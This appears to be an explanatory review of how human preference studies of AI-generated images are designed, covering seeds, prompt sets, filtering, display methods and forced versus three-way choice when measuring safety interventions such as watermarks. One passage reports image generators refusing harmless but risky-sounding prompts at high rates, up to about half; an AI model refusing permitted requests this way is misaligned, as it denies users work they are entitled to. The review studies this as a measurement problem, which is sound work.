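# Human preference studies of generated images: design, no-preference answers, participants, and what they show about safety interventions

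## What a preference study of generated images measures

In a preference study of generated images, people compare pictures from AI image generators and say which is better. Researchers use these studies to rank generators. Developers also use them to learn how much a safety intervention worsens the images. A safety intervention is any change to a generator or its output meant to reduce harm, such as a watermark or a content filter. Participants usually compare a picture made with the intervention to one from the unmodified model, which is the same generator without it. The result is the percentage of answers that favoured the picture made with the intervention. Interpreting that percentage requires knowing how the pictures were made and what question the participants answered.

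### From prompt and seed to image

The generators in most of these studies are diffusion models. *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (Saharia, Chan and colleagues, 2022) describes one of them, Google's Imagen. In training, the developers add random noise to captioned pictures, and a neural network learns to recover the clean picture from the noisy one and its caption. To make a new image, a computer starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, removing some of the noise on each pass until a picture remains. A language model called a text encoder turns the prompt into lists of numbers that guide each pass. Imagen first produces a picture of 64 by 64 pixels this way, and two more diffusion models enlarge it to 256 and then 1,024 pixels a side.

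A random seed, which is a number, determines the starting noise. The same prompt, seed and settings normally produce the same picture. Changing only the seed produces a different picture, often with a different composition, so one image can look better than another by chance alone.

Most diffusion models also use guidance. At each pass the network makes two predictions of the noise in the current image z, one with the prompt c and one without it, and the software combines them:

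ε̃ = w·ε(z, c) + (1 − w)·ε(z)

The guidance weight is w. When w = 1, the second prediction has no effect. When w is above 1, the sum pushes the image further towards the prompt than the first prediction alone would.

Safety guidance, the first intervention considered here, adds a term to the same sum to steer each pass away from unsafe content, such as nudity or gore. Concept erasure aims to stop a model from producing particular content at all, such as an artist's style or explicit imagery. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) sorts the methods into retraining, direct edits to the model's weights, and interventions during generation that leave the weights unchanged, so concept erasure is not sharply separate from safety guidance. A watermark hides a message in the pixels so that software can later recognise the image as AI-generated.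 *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's system, which had marked more than ten billion images and video frames by then. The system adds the watermark after the image is generated, whereas some other schemes build it into the generation process.

That last difference matters a lot for a preference study. A watermark added after generation changes fine pixel values but not the scene. Safety guidance, concept erasure and watermarks that act during generation can change what is in the scene.

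### Four things called quality

"Quality" has at least four meanings in this literature, and participants who are asked only which image is better must each choose one. An image can be free of visible flaws, such as a sixth finger, smeared texture, or a faint grid across the sky. It can also have aesthetic appeal, match the prompt, or be close to the image that the unmodified model would have made from the same prompt and seed. Closeness may be all that matters for a safety intervention, but ordinary benchmarks seldom measure it because most have no original image for comparison.

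Suppose someone asks for "a woman reading on a beach". The unmodified model draws her in a swimsuit. With safety guidance switched on and the seed unchanged, the model draws her in a summer dress, sitting a little further from the water. Both pictures are free of visible defects, equally attractive and match the prompt, so the only loss is closeness to the original image. Most participants would probably have no preference, but a user who wanted the swimsuit for a swimwear catalogue would consider the second picture a failure.

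Which generator people rate higher can depend on whether they are asked about realism or match to the text. In *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation*, Otani, Togashi and colleagues (2023) had people score images from several generators from 1 to 5, once for realism and once for match to the caption. GLIDE scored higher than LAFITE for realism (2.56 to 1.77) but lower for match (2.96 to 3.73). The two qualities can also conflict within a single model. Saharia and colleagues found that a higher guidance weight improves the match to the prompt but makes pictures oversaturated and unnatural unless the software corrects for it.

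Some recent studies ask about each quality separately. *Alchemist* (2025) asked four questions about each pair, on relevance to the prompt, aesthetic quality, richness of detail, and defects. *DynT2I-Eval* (2026) gave participants a checklist for prompt match and told them to ignore style while using it. Other studies combine qualities in one question. For two of its prompt sets, *Dynamic Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance via Online Feedback* (2025) asked participants which image they preferred overall, considering aesthetics and prompt match together. An overall question is reasonable for picking a product, but it is a poor way to find out what an intervention has damaged, because a gain in one quality can hide a loss in the other.

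### From image pair to percentage

The Imagen study of realism illustrates the basic procedure, the pairwise comparison. Saharia and colleagues drew 200 captioned photographs at random from COCO, a standard collection, and had Imagen make a picture from each caption. Participants saw each photograph beside the generated picture and answered the question: "Which image is more photorealistic (looks more real)?" The researchers included control questions with known answers and kept only participants who got at least 80 percent of them right, which left 73 ratings per image. Imagen's score was the share of all answers that favoured its pictures, which was 39.5 percent.

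A share of 50 percent would have meant that participants had no overall preference. Imagen's share was 39.5 percent, so they preferred the photographs, though not overwhelmingly. When the researchers dropped every prompt that mentioned people, Imagen's share rose to 43.9 percent, so the choice of prompts alone moved the result by more than four points. Participants also judged how well each image matched its caption, one image at a time, and Imagen scored 91.4 out of 100 and the photographs 91.9.

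A study of a safety intervention replaces the photograph with the unmodified model's image and keeps the rest of the design. The two versions need to switch sides at random, so that a habit of clicking left does not favour one of them. Some studies also offer a third answer, such as "indifferent", which changes how the results are calculated. The procedure scales well. For example, *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* (2026) describes the public leaderboard of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which ranks image models on blinded pairwise judgments across shared prompts.

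Any such percentage comes from a limited number of people and pictures, and another sample would have given a somewhat different one. A confidence interval is a range around the measured value that expresses this uncertainty. The method behind a 95 percent interval produces ranges that contain the true value in 95 out of 100 repetitions of the study. If 46 percent of 400 independent answers favour the image with the intervention, the 95 percent interval runs from about 41 to 51 percent. With 1,600 answers and the same share, it runs from about 43.6 to 48.4 percent.

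A significance test addresses the same uncertainty by assuming that participants have no real preference and calculating how often chance alone would give a split at least as lopsided as the one in the data. That probability is the p-value, and by convention a result is significant when it is below 5 percent. For 46 percent of 400 answers, the p-value is about 12 percent, so the result is not significant. For 46 percent of 1,600, it is below 0.2 percent. The preference is the same size in both cases, but the larger sample provides more evidence of it. A non-significant result therefore cannot by itself support a claim that quality has not fallen. *Alchemist* used the binomial test, the standard version of this calculation for two-way choices, separately for each of its four questions.

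Independence matters in that example because fifty answers from one person, or about one picture, provide less information than fifty answers from different people about different pictures. *ScoreDial* (2026) accounted for this by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing random samples from the study's own data and measuring how much the result varies. It resampled both the participants and the seeds.

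Chance can change the result of a small study. Otani and colleagues collected 60 ratings for each of 13 photographs and 13 images that the model Stable Diffusion had made from the same captions, then drew small subsets of those ratings 500 times. In some of the draws with few ratings per image, Stable Diffusion scored higher than the real photographs at matching the caption. The captions were ones on which earlier participants had disagreed, so results probably vary less in an average study.

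### Rating one image at a time

The main alternative to pairwise comparison is to show one image and ask for a score, usually from 1 to 5. The average over participants is the mean opinion score, which *Perceptual Visual Quality Assessment* (Zhou, Amirpour and colleagues, 2025) describes as one of the two usual summaries of such tests. A single rating can be interpreted on its own, whereas a pairwise win may mean that the winner is good or that its opponent is bad, and it doesn't show how either would compare with a later model. Otani and colleagues chose single ratings for these reasons.

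Ratings on a scale are noisy because people differ over what a 3 means. Krippendorff's alpha, a common measure of agreement between participants, is 1 when they agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance. With ordinary labels on a five-point scale, Otani and colleagues measured an alpha of 0.18 for overall quality and 0.07 for match to the caption. More specific wording, such as asking whether the picture looked AI-generated or real, raised these figures substantially, to 0.39 and 0.26, but agreement was still low.

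Raters agree especially poorly when they score visible flaws on a 1-to-5 scale. In *Skill-Aligned Annotation for Reliable Evaluation in Text-to-Image Generation* (Eldesokey, Ramazanova and colleagues, 2026), six professionals scored images from three models for flaws and realism. Alpha was 0.39, and on 62 percent of the images the highest and lowest scores were at least two points apart. The same six then marked the flawed regions with a brush, and alpha on the share of the image they marked was 0.82. They evidently agreed on where the flaws were but not on how many points to deduct for them. The study was small, with thirty prompts and six experts, but the confidence intervals for the two alphas do not overlap.

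Pairwise comparison is, on balance, the better design for studying safety interventions. The usual objection is that the result depends on which model is chosen for comparison, but here that is always the unmodified model. The remaining drawback is that pairs are unrealistic. A user of an image generator sees one picture, never the version without a watermark, and people can spot differences side by side that they would otherwise miss. Gowal and colleagues therefore used pairs within their own team and asked outside participants to find flaws in single images. The second design measures an artefact rate, the share of images in which people report a flaw, with and without the watermark.

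### Why computed scores do not replace people

Software can score images in seconds, and the scores are useful during development. Peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR, compares an altered image with its original pixel by pixel and reports the average error on a logarithmic scale. It counts errors equally wherever they fall, but Zhou and colleagues point out that people overlook flaws in busy textures and notice them in smooth areas. Shifting a whole photograph sideways by one pixel also lowers PSNR steeply, though no viewer would mind.

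Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, compares the statistics of a set of generated images with those of a set of real ones, and lower is better. It can't be used to assess a single picture, and it can rank models wrongly. In tests by Otani and colleagues, CogView2 had the best FID of four models, but people placed it third for realism and preferred Stable Diffusion. Two of the generators also scored higher than real photographs on CLIPScore, a computed measure of how well a picture matches its text, although people rated the photographs highest. Kasaei, Aghayari and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, observe that researchers often adopt such metrics out of convention, without checking them against human judgment. Gowal and colleagues used PSNR only to rank candidate watermarks against each other and relied on people to decide whether a watermark was invisible.

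### How well researchers report their studies

A human study is better than a computed score only if readers can tell how it was done, and in 2023 they mostly could not. Otani and colleagues surveyed 37 papers on text-to-image generation, nearly all from 2017 to 2022, and found human evaluation in only 20. Of those 20, 18 gave the number of images, 11 the number of participants, 4 the number of ratings per image and 3 the pay. None reported how much the participants agreed with each other. Many used fewer than 100 images per model, which Otani and colleagues considered too few, although they put the number needed for a stable ranking at more than 500 in one passage and more than 100 in another.

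It is hard to tell whether things have improved since, because there seems to be no comparable count of image papers from 2025 or 2026. The nearest evidence is from video and text generation. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Human Evaluation Protocol for Text-to-Video Models*, reviewed 89 papers on video generation. Forty-four had no human evaluation, and only two used agreement between participants as a quality check. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, reviewed 284 papers on text generation from 2024 and 2025. Of these, 77 percent gave the number of participants and 46 percent gave a measure of agreement, but only 9 percent reported statistical measures such as confidence intervals. None had calculated in advance how many answers it needed. The median paper reported 7 of the 20 details on the reviewers' list. The 46 percent for agreement is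 much higher than the zero out of 20 for image papers, but practices differ between fields, so it is weak evidence of a trend in image research.

Some image papers show that good reporting is now possible. *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models via Progressive Seed Pruning* (2026) reports that 249 participants judged 8,295 images, with three participants judging each image and 80.3 percent agreement. *KnowVis* (2026) trained its participants, admitted only those who passed a test, and measured an alpha of 0.72 before anyone discussed disagreements. *ScoreDial* fixed its rules for excluding participants before the analysis and gave 95 percent intervals, and *TextCanvasBench* (2026) reports both agreement and intervals. None of the papers in the 2023 survey reported agreement. These examples are hand-picked, so they are weak evidence about the typical paper.

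Some otherwise careful studies still don't test results that look comparable. *AnyStyle* (2026), which presents a method for restyling 3D scenes, had 40 participants compare that method with a rival and balanced which one appeared as A and which as B. The difference in how well the methods applied the style was large, and the paper reports two significance tests for it. The results for how well each method preserved the original content looked comparable, but the researchers didn't test them.

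## Setting the question and building the image pairs

Before a developer recruits participants, someone writes the question, chooses the prompts, generates the images, perhaps discards some of them, and decides how to display them. These choices limit what the study can show, and any of them can hide a loss of quality, usually unintentionally.

### What the question asks

Changing the question can change how image generators rank. Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen (2024), in *Finding the Subjective Truth*, showed phone users pairs of images from four generators and collected more than 700,000 votes on each of three questions. On "Which image do you prefer?", Stable Diffusion came last and DALL-E 3 second. When the question was which image was more plausible and had "fewer odd or impossible-looking things", Stable Diffusion came second and DALL-E 3 last. The shift was modest. The paper's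 scores imply that Stable Diffusion would beat DALL-E 3 in about 48 percent of comparisons on preference and 51 percent on plausibility. A fault had spoiled Stable Diffusion's images for 19 of the 282 prompts, which probably lowered its scores on both questions. The difference between the two questions is therefore more reliable evidence than its rank on either one.

"Which do you prefer?" is a question about taste, so an even split shows only that people like the two sets of pictures about equally. "Which is better?" shows no more than that unless it names a criterion. Some researchers try to make these questions more precise with instructions. *An Empirical Study and Analysis of Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) told participants to follow their personal preference, and suggested that anyone unsure consider image quality, match to the prompt and aesthetics. *Prompt Refinement with Image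 Pivot for Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) told participants to choose a more attractive and less distorted picture over one that matched the prompt only slightly better, and to decide by the prompt when the two were about equally attractive. Such instructions probably make answers more consistent, but they also build the researchers' weighting into the result. Under the second paper's rule, an intervention that made pictures slightly prettier but slightly less faithful to the prompt could win.

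The question "Which has been altered?" tests whether a change is visible, and Gowal and colleagues put it to their own team when developing watermarks. If people who know what to look for do no better than guessing, the change is effectively invisible to them under those viewing conditions. A visible change, however, may be harmless or even welcome. Participants may also see plainly that two pictures differ but not know which one came from the modified model. Shown the swimsuit and the summer dress from the earlier example, they would have to guess, and their guesses would look like evidence that the change was invisible.

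Showing the original avoids that problem. *Subjective Image Quality Assessment with Boosted Triplet Comparisons* (Men, Lin and colleagues, 2021) placed an original photograph between two altered versions and asked which looked more similar to the middle one. A developer could do the same by placing the unmodified model's image between images from two candidate interventions. The answers would show which candidate's image looked closer to the original, but not how close either was.

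Asking participants "Do you see a flaw?" about one image at a time gives an artefact rate. This rate can support a claim that users will notice no more defects than before, but not that the images are as attractive or as faithful to the prompt, since a dull picture of the wrong subject may have no flaws.

### Matched pairs and the problem of the seed

When software adds a watermark after generation, researchers can easily make the ideal comparison, between the same image with and without the watermark. The two images in this matched pair differ only in the watermark, so a consistent preference for one of them must come from it.

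An intervention that acts during generation leaves no unmodified original to compare against, so researchers usually run both versions of the model with the same prompt and seed. This works because the starting noise largely fixes the scene. *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* (2024) reports that when the seed was switched partway through generation, the finished image still followed the first seed. The two images match less closely as the intervention gets stronger, and the method fails for watermarks that write their message into the starting noise.

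If the two pictures in a pair come from unrelated seeds, they differ for reasons that have nothing to do with the intervention. *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* compared 1,024 seeds on Stable Diffusion 2.0, using 10,000 prompts for each. The best seed had an FID of 21.60 and the worst 31.97, and the ranking of seeds largely held on a fresh set of prompts. Some seeds tended to produce grey pictures, and others pictures with a border. These are computed scores from an old model, so they are weak evidence of how strongly people would react to the same differences today. Later work such as *Seed Selection for Human-Oriented Image Reconstruction via Guided Diffusion* (2025) still treats the choice of seed as critical.

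A simple calculation shows how this variation hides an effect. Suppose that in same-seed pairs 60 percent of answers favour the unmodified model. Now give the two versions unrelated seeds, and suppose that in three-quarters of the pairs one picture is so much better by luck that everyone chooses it. Luck favours each side equally often, so those pairs split 50–50. The intervention affects only the remaining quarter, and the overall share for the unmodified model is

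0.75 × 50% + 0.25 × 60% = 52.5%

With 400 independent answers, a share of 60 percent is far beyond what chance would produce, but a share of 52.5 percent is not significant (p is about 0.32). The gap from 50 percent is a quarter of the size, so detecting it would take about sixteen times as many answers. By shrinking the gap, careless pairing helps a developer who hopes to report that nothing changed.

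The 52.5 percent is still a valid estimate of how often someone who generated one image from each version would prefer the one from the unmodified version. That is the relevant number for some product decisions, but it is a poor measure of whether the intervention does any damage.

It is better to use many seeds and give each one to both the safer model and the unmodified model. Using one fixed seed for all of the safer model's pictures and a different one for all of the unmodified model's is worse than drawing seeds at random. If one of those two seeds adds borders, the borders will look like an effect of the intervention, and adding more prompts won't help.

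When a commercial service doesn't let users set the seed, as some don't, researchers can generate several images per prompt and compare them all, which reduces the effect of chance. Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen made four images per prompt with each of their four models and paired every image with all twelve from the other models, giving 96 comparisons per prompt and question.

A safety study could also check how much the seed matters by adding some pairs that the unmodified model made from different seeds. If participants mostly agree on which image in each of these pairs is better, many of the answers depend on chance differences between seeds. The dataset in *Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) includes same-model pairs of this kind.

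No pairing method detects a loss of variety. A model that draws nearly the same woman for every request could still tie with the unmodified model in every pair. Gowal and colleagues warn that watermarks built into generation risk making a model's pictures less diverse.

### Choosing the prompts and counting the refusals

To support a claim about ordinary use, a study needs prompts that resemble ordinary requests, in roughly the proportions people make them. Public benchmarks are convenient but unrepresentative. For example, the set that Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen assembled includes the deliberately misspelled "Tcennis rpacket", which tests whether a model can guess what someone meant. Even ordinary requests are mostly far from the content that a safety intervention targets. An intervention against nudity may leave landscapes unchanged but spoil pictures of swimmers, breastfeeding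 mothers and classical statues, so the study also needs a separate group of harmless prompts close to the blocked subject.

Studies of watermarks also need a group of images in which small changes are easy to see. Gowal and colleagues list black-and-white images, logos with a few uniform colours, slow gradients, pixel art and sparse drawings. Standard collections of photographs contain few of these. The results for such images should be reported separately, because an overall average can hide them. If 5 percent of the pairs are line drawings and only one answer in ten favours the watermarked version, while answers for the other pairs split evenly, the watermarked version still receives 48 percent of all answers.

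Harmless prompts near a blocked subject often produce no picture. In *OVERT*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) assembled 4,600 prompts that sound risky but are not, such as a request to illustrate a tutorial on using fireworks to destroy infrastructure in the game Minecraft. They tested five systems on a sample of these prompts and counted an error message, a blacked-out image or a positive result from a safety checker as a refusal. Average refusal rates ranged from 2.0 percent for Stable Diffusion 3.5 to 51.7 percent for DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT. DALL-E 3 refused only 18.5 percent through its programming interface, so a study should use the same version of the product that users get. These rates would be much lower for everyday requests, because the researchers selected prompts that another model tended to refuse.

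When a model refuses a prompt, there is no pair to judge, so the preference result leaves that prompt out. Suppose a developer tries 1,000 harmless prompts and the safer model refuses 150. Participants judge the remaining 850 pairs and split evenly, so the developer reports 50 percent. If each refusal counted as a win for the unmodified model, the safer model's share would be 42.5 percent. Neither number is enough alone, because a refusal and a slightly worse picture are different kinds of loss. The clearest report gives the preference result for the judged pairs alongside the refusal rate for each group of prompts. Refusals of harmful prompts belong in a separate count, since the developer wanted them.

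Refusals also cluster by subject, which changes the mix of pictures that participants see. In the tests by Cheng and colleagues, FLUX1.1-Pro refused 86.5 percent of the harmless prompts about violence but only 3 percent of those about copyright. Few pairs about violence would remain, although the filter is most active on that subject. The same happens with newer systems. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), a test of stereotypes in generated images, reports that Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no image for 21.2 percent of requests, including 44.0 percent of those about race. For OpenAI's GPT Image 2, the overall figure was 0.3 percent. As the paper notes, Nano Banana 2's average score is therefore based on a different set of prompts from the other generators' scores.

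If researchers reword a refused prompt until the model accepts it, they change the test. Cheng and colleagues had a language model rewrite refused prompts about sexual content and illegal activities. Refusals fell, but only 66 percent of the sexual content prompts and 44 percent of the illegal activity prompts kept their original meaning. Some services also rewrite prompts automatically, so two versions of a product may generate images from different text even when the user typed the same words.

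### Filtering out failed images

Researchers sometimes remove bad images before the comparison. Galinska, Pogodzinski and Lenssen (2026) did so in *CSFlow*, which tested a method that concentrates a generator's effort on the details human eyes see best. The method isn't a safety intervention, but a safety team might well copy the study's design. They made each pair from the same prompt and seed. Volunteers first looked at single images and marked each one correct or incorrect. Extra legs, merged objects and garbled text made an image incorrect, while odd colours and textures were acceptable. A pair went forward only if both images passed, as 126 of 381 did. In the second stage, 49 participants made 393 judgements and chose the new method's image in 65 percent of them, with a 95 percent interval from 60.0 to 69.4.

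The filter suited the question because Galinska and colleagues wanted to know whether textures looked more realistic, and they state that their method doesn't affect large errors such as missing legs. They also checked that the filter treated both versions alike. The pass rates were 54 percent for the new method and 55 percent for the unmodified model, although the interval around that difference includes gaps of several points.

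Still, the 65 percent applies to only a third of the pairs. If participants had seen all 381 pairs, always chosen a correct image over an incorrect one, and split evenly when both were incorrect, the new method's share would have been about 54 percent. Whether a user has a good or bad experience with this model depends mostly on failures that neither version prevents.

The same filter could hide real damage from a safety intervention. Suppose 10 percent of the unmodified model's images fail and the intervention raises that to 30 percent, but the images that succeed are equally good. If failures are independent, 63 percent of the pairs pass the filter, and participants split evenly on them. The developer reports no loss. Without the filter, the safer model's image is the only failure in 27 percent of pairs and the unmodified model's image is the only failure in 7 percent. The share for the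 safer model is then

0.63 × 50% + 0.07 × 100% + 0.03 × 50% = 40%

where the last term covers the pairs in which both fail. A safety study should therefore show participants the pairs unfiltered, or at least report the failure rate of each version as a main result. The first stage of the *CSFlow* study is a perfectly good way to measure it. Generating several pictures and keeping the nicest is the same filter in a less visible form, and papers seldom record how often it happened.

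### How the pictures appear on the screen

Display settings affect which differences people can see. Shrinking an image to fit the screen blends neighbouring pixels and may erase the fine pattern that a watermark leaves, so images should appear at their original resolution. Galinska and colleagues showed theirs at the full 512 by 512 pixels and asked participants to use a laptop or a larger device. The phone users in Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen's study spent about 12.5 seconds on a session of up to three comparisons. That may be enough time for a first impression of style, but such a session is a poor test of whether people notice faint marks in a clear sky.

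Even when the two versions swap sides at random, it is worth checking whether participants favour one side, because answers based on side pull the result towards 50 percent. Testolina, Jenadeleh and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-grained subjective visual quality assessment for high-fidelity compressed images*, included comparisons of two identical pictures and found a marked tendency to answer "right", which vanished once they removed unreliable participants.

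Studies most often show the two pictures side by side. This makes comparison demanding because, as Men and colleagues explain, a viewer has to remember a detail from one picture while looking for it in the other. Showing the pictures one after the other, with a grey screen between them, also relies on memory. Alternating them in the same place makes the task easier because anything that differs appears to change.

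*In-place Double Stimulus Methodology for Subjective Assessment of High Quality Images* (2025) presents a rating method in which participants hold a button to switch between an original photograph and a compressed copy, then rate the damage from 0 to 100. The software allows at most two switches a second, because faster switching makes the picture flicker and exaggerates the damage. The ratings correlated well with those from a more precise method (0.89 overall), but participants disagreed about medium levels of damage, and a few compressed copies scored better than their originals. The researchers discarded 104 of 179 batches of answers as unreliable. They didn't run a side-by-side version for comparison, so the study doesn't show how much the switching helped.

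Men and colleagues measured the effect of display more directly, in what they call boosted comparisons. They enlarged the pictures, amplified the pixel differences from the original, and made each altered picture flicker against the original eight times a second. They measured the size of an alteration in just noticeable differences, or JNDs. One JND is a difference that half of viewers detect. The other half guess and are right half the time, so 75 percent of answers are correct. When the difference was about a quarter of a JND, participants using the plain display identified the altered photograph correctly 52 percent of the time, barely better than guessing. With all three boosts, they were right 88 percent of the time.

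Researchers can convert boosted results back to ordinary viewing, but only with extra data. Testolina and colleagues, who were developing a test method for the committee behind the JPEG image format, ran a large boosted study and a smaller plain one in which participants switched between the pictures by hand. Differences looked about twice as large in the boosted study. The best-fitting conversion used a separate curve for each combination of photograph and compression method, so a watermark developer can't simply halve the boosted differences. All of this work used damaged photographs, so the numbers may not apply to watermarks on generated images.

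Whether a more sensitive test is better depends on the claim. Men and colleagues quote an earlier assessment that the flicker test highlights differences "regardless of whether they are noticeable in the absence of a reference". Users have no such reference, so a watermark that people detect only under flicker may never bother anyone. But a designer may enlarge a picture for a poster or raise its contrast, and either could expose a mark that was invisible in a browser. If a boosted test finds no difference, that is therefore strong evidence that the change is invisible. Finding out whether users would notice or care about a difference it does detect requires a plain display at normal size, preferably with one picture at a time.

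Alternating display is also useful only when the two pictures line up. If safety guidance has moved the woman on the beach a little further from the water, she will jump across the screen when the display switches, and every participant will notice a difference unrelated to quality. Side-by-side display is better for those pairs, even though it makes fine differences harder to see.

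## Choosing the answer options: forced choice or a third answer

In a forced choice, participants must pick one of the two images, so anyone who is unsure has to guess. A three-way choice adds an answer such as "no preference". The format matters more in studies of safety interventions than in most other studies of image generators, because a watermarked image and its original may look the same to nearly everyone.

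### What each format does with an unsure participant

Suppose 100 people compare an image with and without a watermark, and 40 of them can't decide. Under forced choice, those 40 have to guess. If they guess at random, about 20 will pick the watermarked image, though the number could easily be anywhere from 14 to 26. The researchers can't tell these guesses from the 60 real preferences. Offering a third answer, such as "no preference", removes this noise and shows how many people were undecided.

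A third answer also distinguishes two situations that look identical under forced choice. A 50–50 split may come from 100 people who saw no difference, or from 50 who clearly preferred the watermarked image and 50 who clearly preferred the one without the watermark. In the second case, half the participants think the watermark made the picture worse.

A third answer also has drawbacks. Some participants click "left" on a faint hunch, while others answer "no preference" unless the difference is obvious, so the no-preference rate depends partly on how cautious participants are. Participants who feel they are guessing may also lean slightly towards the original, and a study that would detect this lean with forced choice can miss it if they are allowed to answer "no preference".

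### From Fechner to Imagen 3

*Relaxed forced choice improves performance of visual quality assessment methods* (Jenadeleh, Zagermann and colleagues, 2023) traces both the method and the third answer to Gustav Fechner, who founded the experimental study of sensation more than 150 years ago. Fechner let his participants give undecided answers and divided those equally between the two options before analysing the data. About a century later, signal detection theory, which treats perception as a decision made from noisy evidence, discredited the practice.

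Research on image compression also mostly used forced choice. The JPEG committee's 2015 standard for testing whether compression is visible prescribed it. Researchers testing candidates for a newer format, JPEG XS, offered an undecided answer anyway. They said it reduced stress and fatigue but gave no evidence. The committee has since adopted Fechner's approach. *Evaluation of Objective Image Quality Metrics for High-Fidelity Image Compression* (Mohammadi, Jenadeleh and colleagues, 2025) describes AIC-3, a standard then still in development, which offers "Left", "Right" and "Not Sure" and splits the unsure answers equally.

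In image generation, the 2022 Imagen study used both formats. Its comparison with real photographs, described earlier, was a forced choice. To compare Imagen with other generators, Saharia and colleagues showed participants eight images from each of two models and asked which set was of higher quality and which better represented the caption. The answers were "I prefer set A", "I am indifferent" and "I prefer set B". Because the questions were about quality and accuracy but the answers were about preference, someone who thought set A was better made but liked both sets equally had no truthful answer that addressed the question.

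Google's *Imagen 3* (2024) fixed the mismatch between question and answers. For overall preference, participants imagined using a tool that makes an image from the prompt, and chose the image they would rather see. They were told to select "I am indifferent" if "both images are equally appealing". It is still somewhat unclear what they should select when both images are equally bad, or when both are good but hard to compare.

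### What the wording lets people express

People decline to choose for several reasons, and no single label suits all of them.

| What the participant thinks | "No preference" | "Not sure" | "About the same" | "Both good" / "Both bad" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I can't see any difference | Fits | Fits if the question has a right answer | Fits | Fits, but also requires a verdict on quality |
| They differ, and I like them equally | Fits | Poor fit | Ambiguous | Fits if both are clearly good or bad |
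| They differ, and I can't decide which is better | Partial fit | Fits | Poor fit | Poor fit |
| Both are ruined | Fits, but hides the failure | Poor fit | Fits, but hides the failure | "Both bad" fits |

In the example of the woman on the beach, someone who likes the swimsuit and the summer dress equally can truthfully answer "no preference". "About the same" might mean that the pictures are equally good or that they look alike, which they don't. "Not sure" suggests that there is a correct answer the participant has failed to find, which makes sense for "Which image has been altered?" but is odd for a question about taste.

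Researchers often define "tie" in the instructions. The instructions in *SIPO* (2025), a paper on training diffusion models on people's preferences, allowed participants to answer "tie" only if the two results were "essentially indistinguishable" in prompt match and visual quality. This strict definition probably lowers the number of ties. The study also recorded a tie when a group of four participants had no majority, so "tie" in its results can mean that people saw no difference or that they disagreed.

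*Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (2026) uses a broader definition. Participants chose the image that better matched a prompt, and could answer "tie/no clear preference" if both were "similarly valid or similarly invalid". Combining the two cases was harmless there, because the researchers only wanted to know whether people recognised the correct image. It would be a poor choice for a safety study, because if a model drew hands as badly after concept erasure as before, the developer couldn't tell from "no clear preference" whether both images were bad or both were good.

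No published experiment seems to have compared these wordings on the same pairs of generated images, so the size of the effect is unknown. A study's exact wording is a more reliable guide than the name of its design. *Deep learning-based denoising in cardiac CT*, for example, calls its comparison of heart scans "forced-choice", although the two radiologists could score a pair as equal.

### A direct test of the two formats

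Jenadeleh and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of forced and three-way choice for image judgments. Their 254 participants, recruited on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk, saw two pictures of scattered dots and chose the one with more. One picture always had 300 dots and the other had 302 to 340. The study used dots rather than photographs because light compression can remove noise and make a photograph look better than its original, which leaves no reliable correct answer.

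Everyone used both formats, in random order. Each format had 40 real questions and 10 easy ones to catch careless participants, and the pictures stayed on the screen for five seconds. After each format, participants filled in a standard workload questionnaire. The researchers excluded 19 people who failed three or more of the easy questions or skipped too many, which left 235. They then split every "not sure" answer into half a right answer and half a wrong one, and fitted a curve to the share of right answers:

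ψ(x) = ½ + ½ Φ((x − μ)/σ)

Here x is the number of extra dots, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1. The ½ at the front allows for guessing, and σ sets how gradually the curve rises. The threshold, μ, is the number of extra dots that equals one just noticeable difference.

| Measure | Forced choice | With "not sure" |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand, median (0–100) | 77.5 | 75.0 |
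| Total workload, median (0–100) | 57.5 | 57.5 |
| Deviance (lower means a better fit) | 37.00 | 23.31 |
| Rank correlation with the number of dots | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Threshold, in extra dots | 25.18 | 27.10 |
| Width of the threshold's 95% interval, in dots | 3.11 | 3.40 |

The "not sure" button made the task slightly less mentally demanding, a statistically significant difference. Total workload and the other parts of the questionnaire, such as effort and frustration, didn't change significantly. With the button, the data fitted the curve better and the share of right answers followed the number of dots more closely, but the threshold was no more precise.

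The evidence that a third answer improves measurement is weaker than the paper suggests. The paper describes the improvement in fit as large (an effect size of 0.98) and the improvement in correlation as medium (0.79). Both effect sizes come from bootstrap samples, so they seem to compare each improvement with the uncertainty of the estimates, not with the variation between people. If so, either improvement could be due to chance. The results favour the third answer, but they don't show that it measures quality much better.

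Because the threshold changes with the answer format, researchers shouldn't compare a threshold from a forced-choice study with one from a three-way study. Jenadeleh and colleagues tested whether the shape of this curve is the same with and without a "not sure" option, and rejected that hypothesis (p = 0.02). Testolina and colleagues and Mohammadi and colleagues both state that earlier research found the shape to be the same.

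The threshold may have risen because unsure people know a little more than they think, so splitting their answers equally discards information. In the paper's counts, 71.7 percent of answers were right under forced choice, compared with 70.3 percent when participants could answer "not sure" and those answers were split equally. Participants answered "not sure" 931 times, and the two percentages would match if they had guessed instead and been right 65 percent of the time. This gap is what one would expect if unsure people do know more than they think, though chance may account for some of it too.

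A third answer reduces guessing but doesn't eliminate it. On the hardest pairs in the dot study, 300 dots against 302, participants chose "not sure" in only 64 of 464 answers (14 percent). Of the other 400 answers, 210 were right and 190 wrong, which is close to chance, so most people who couldn't tell the difference evidently picked a side anyway. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in people's preferences between AI models. Ties were more common when two models were closely matched, but even then the median tie rate was only 21.1 percent.

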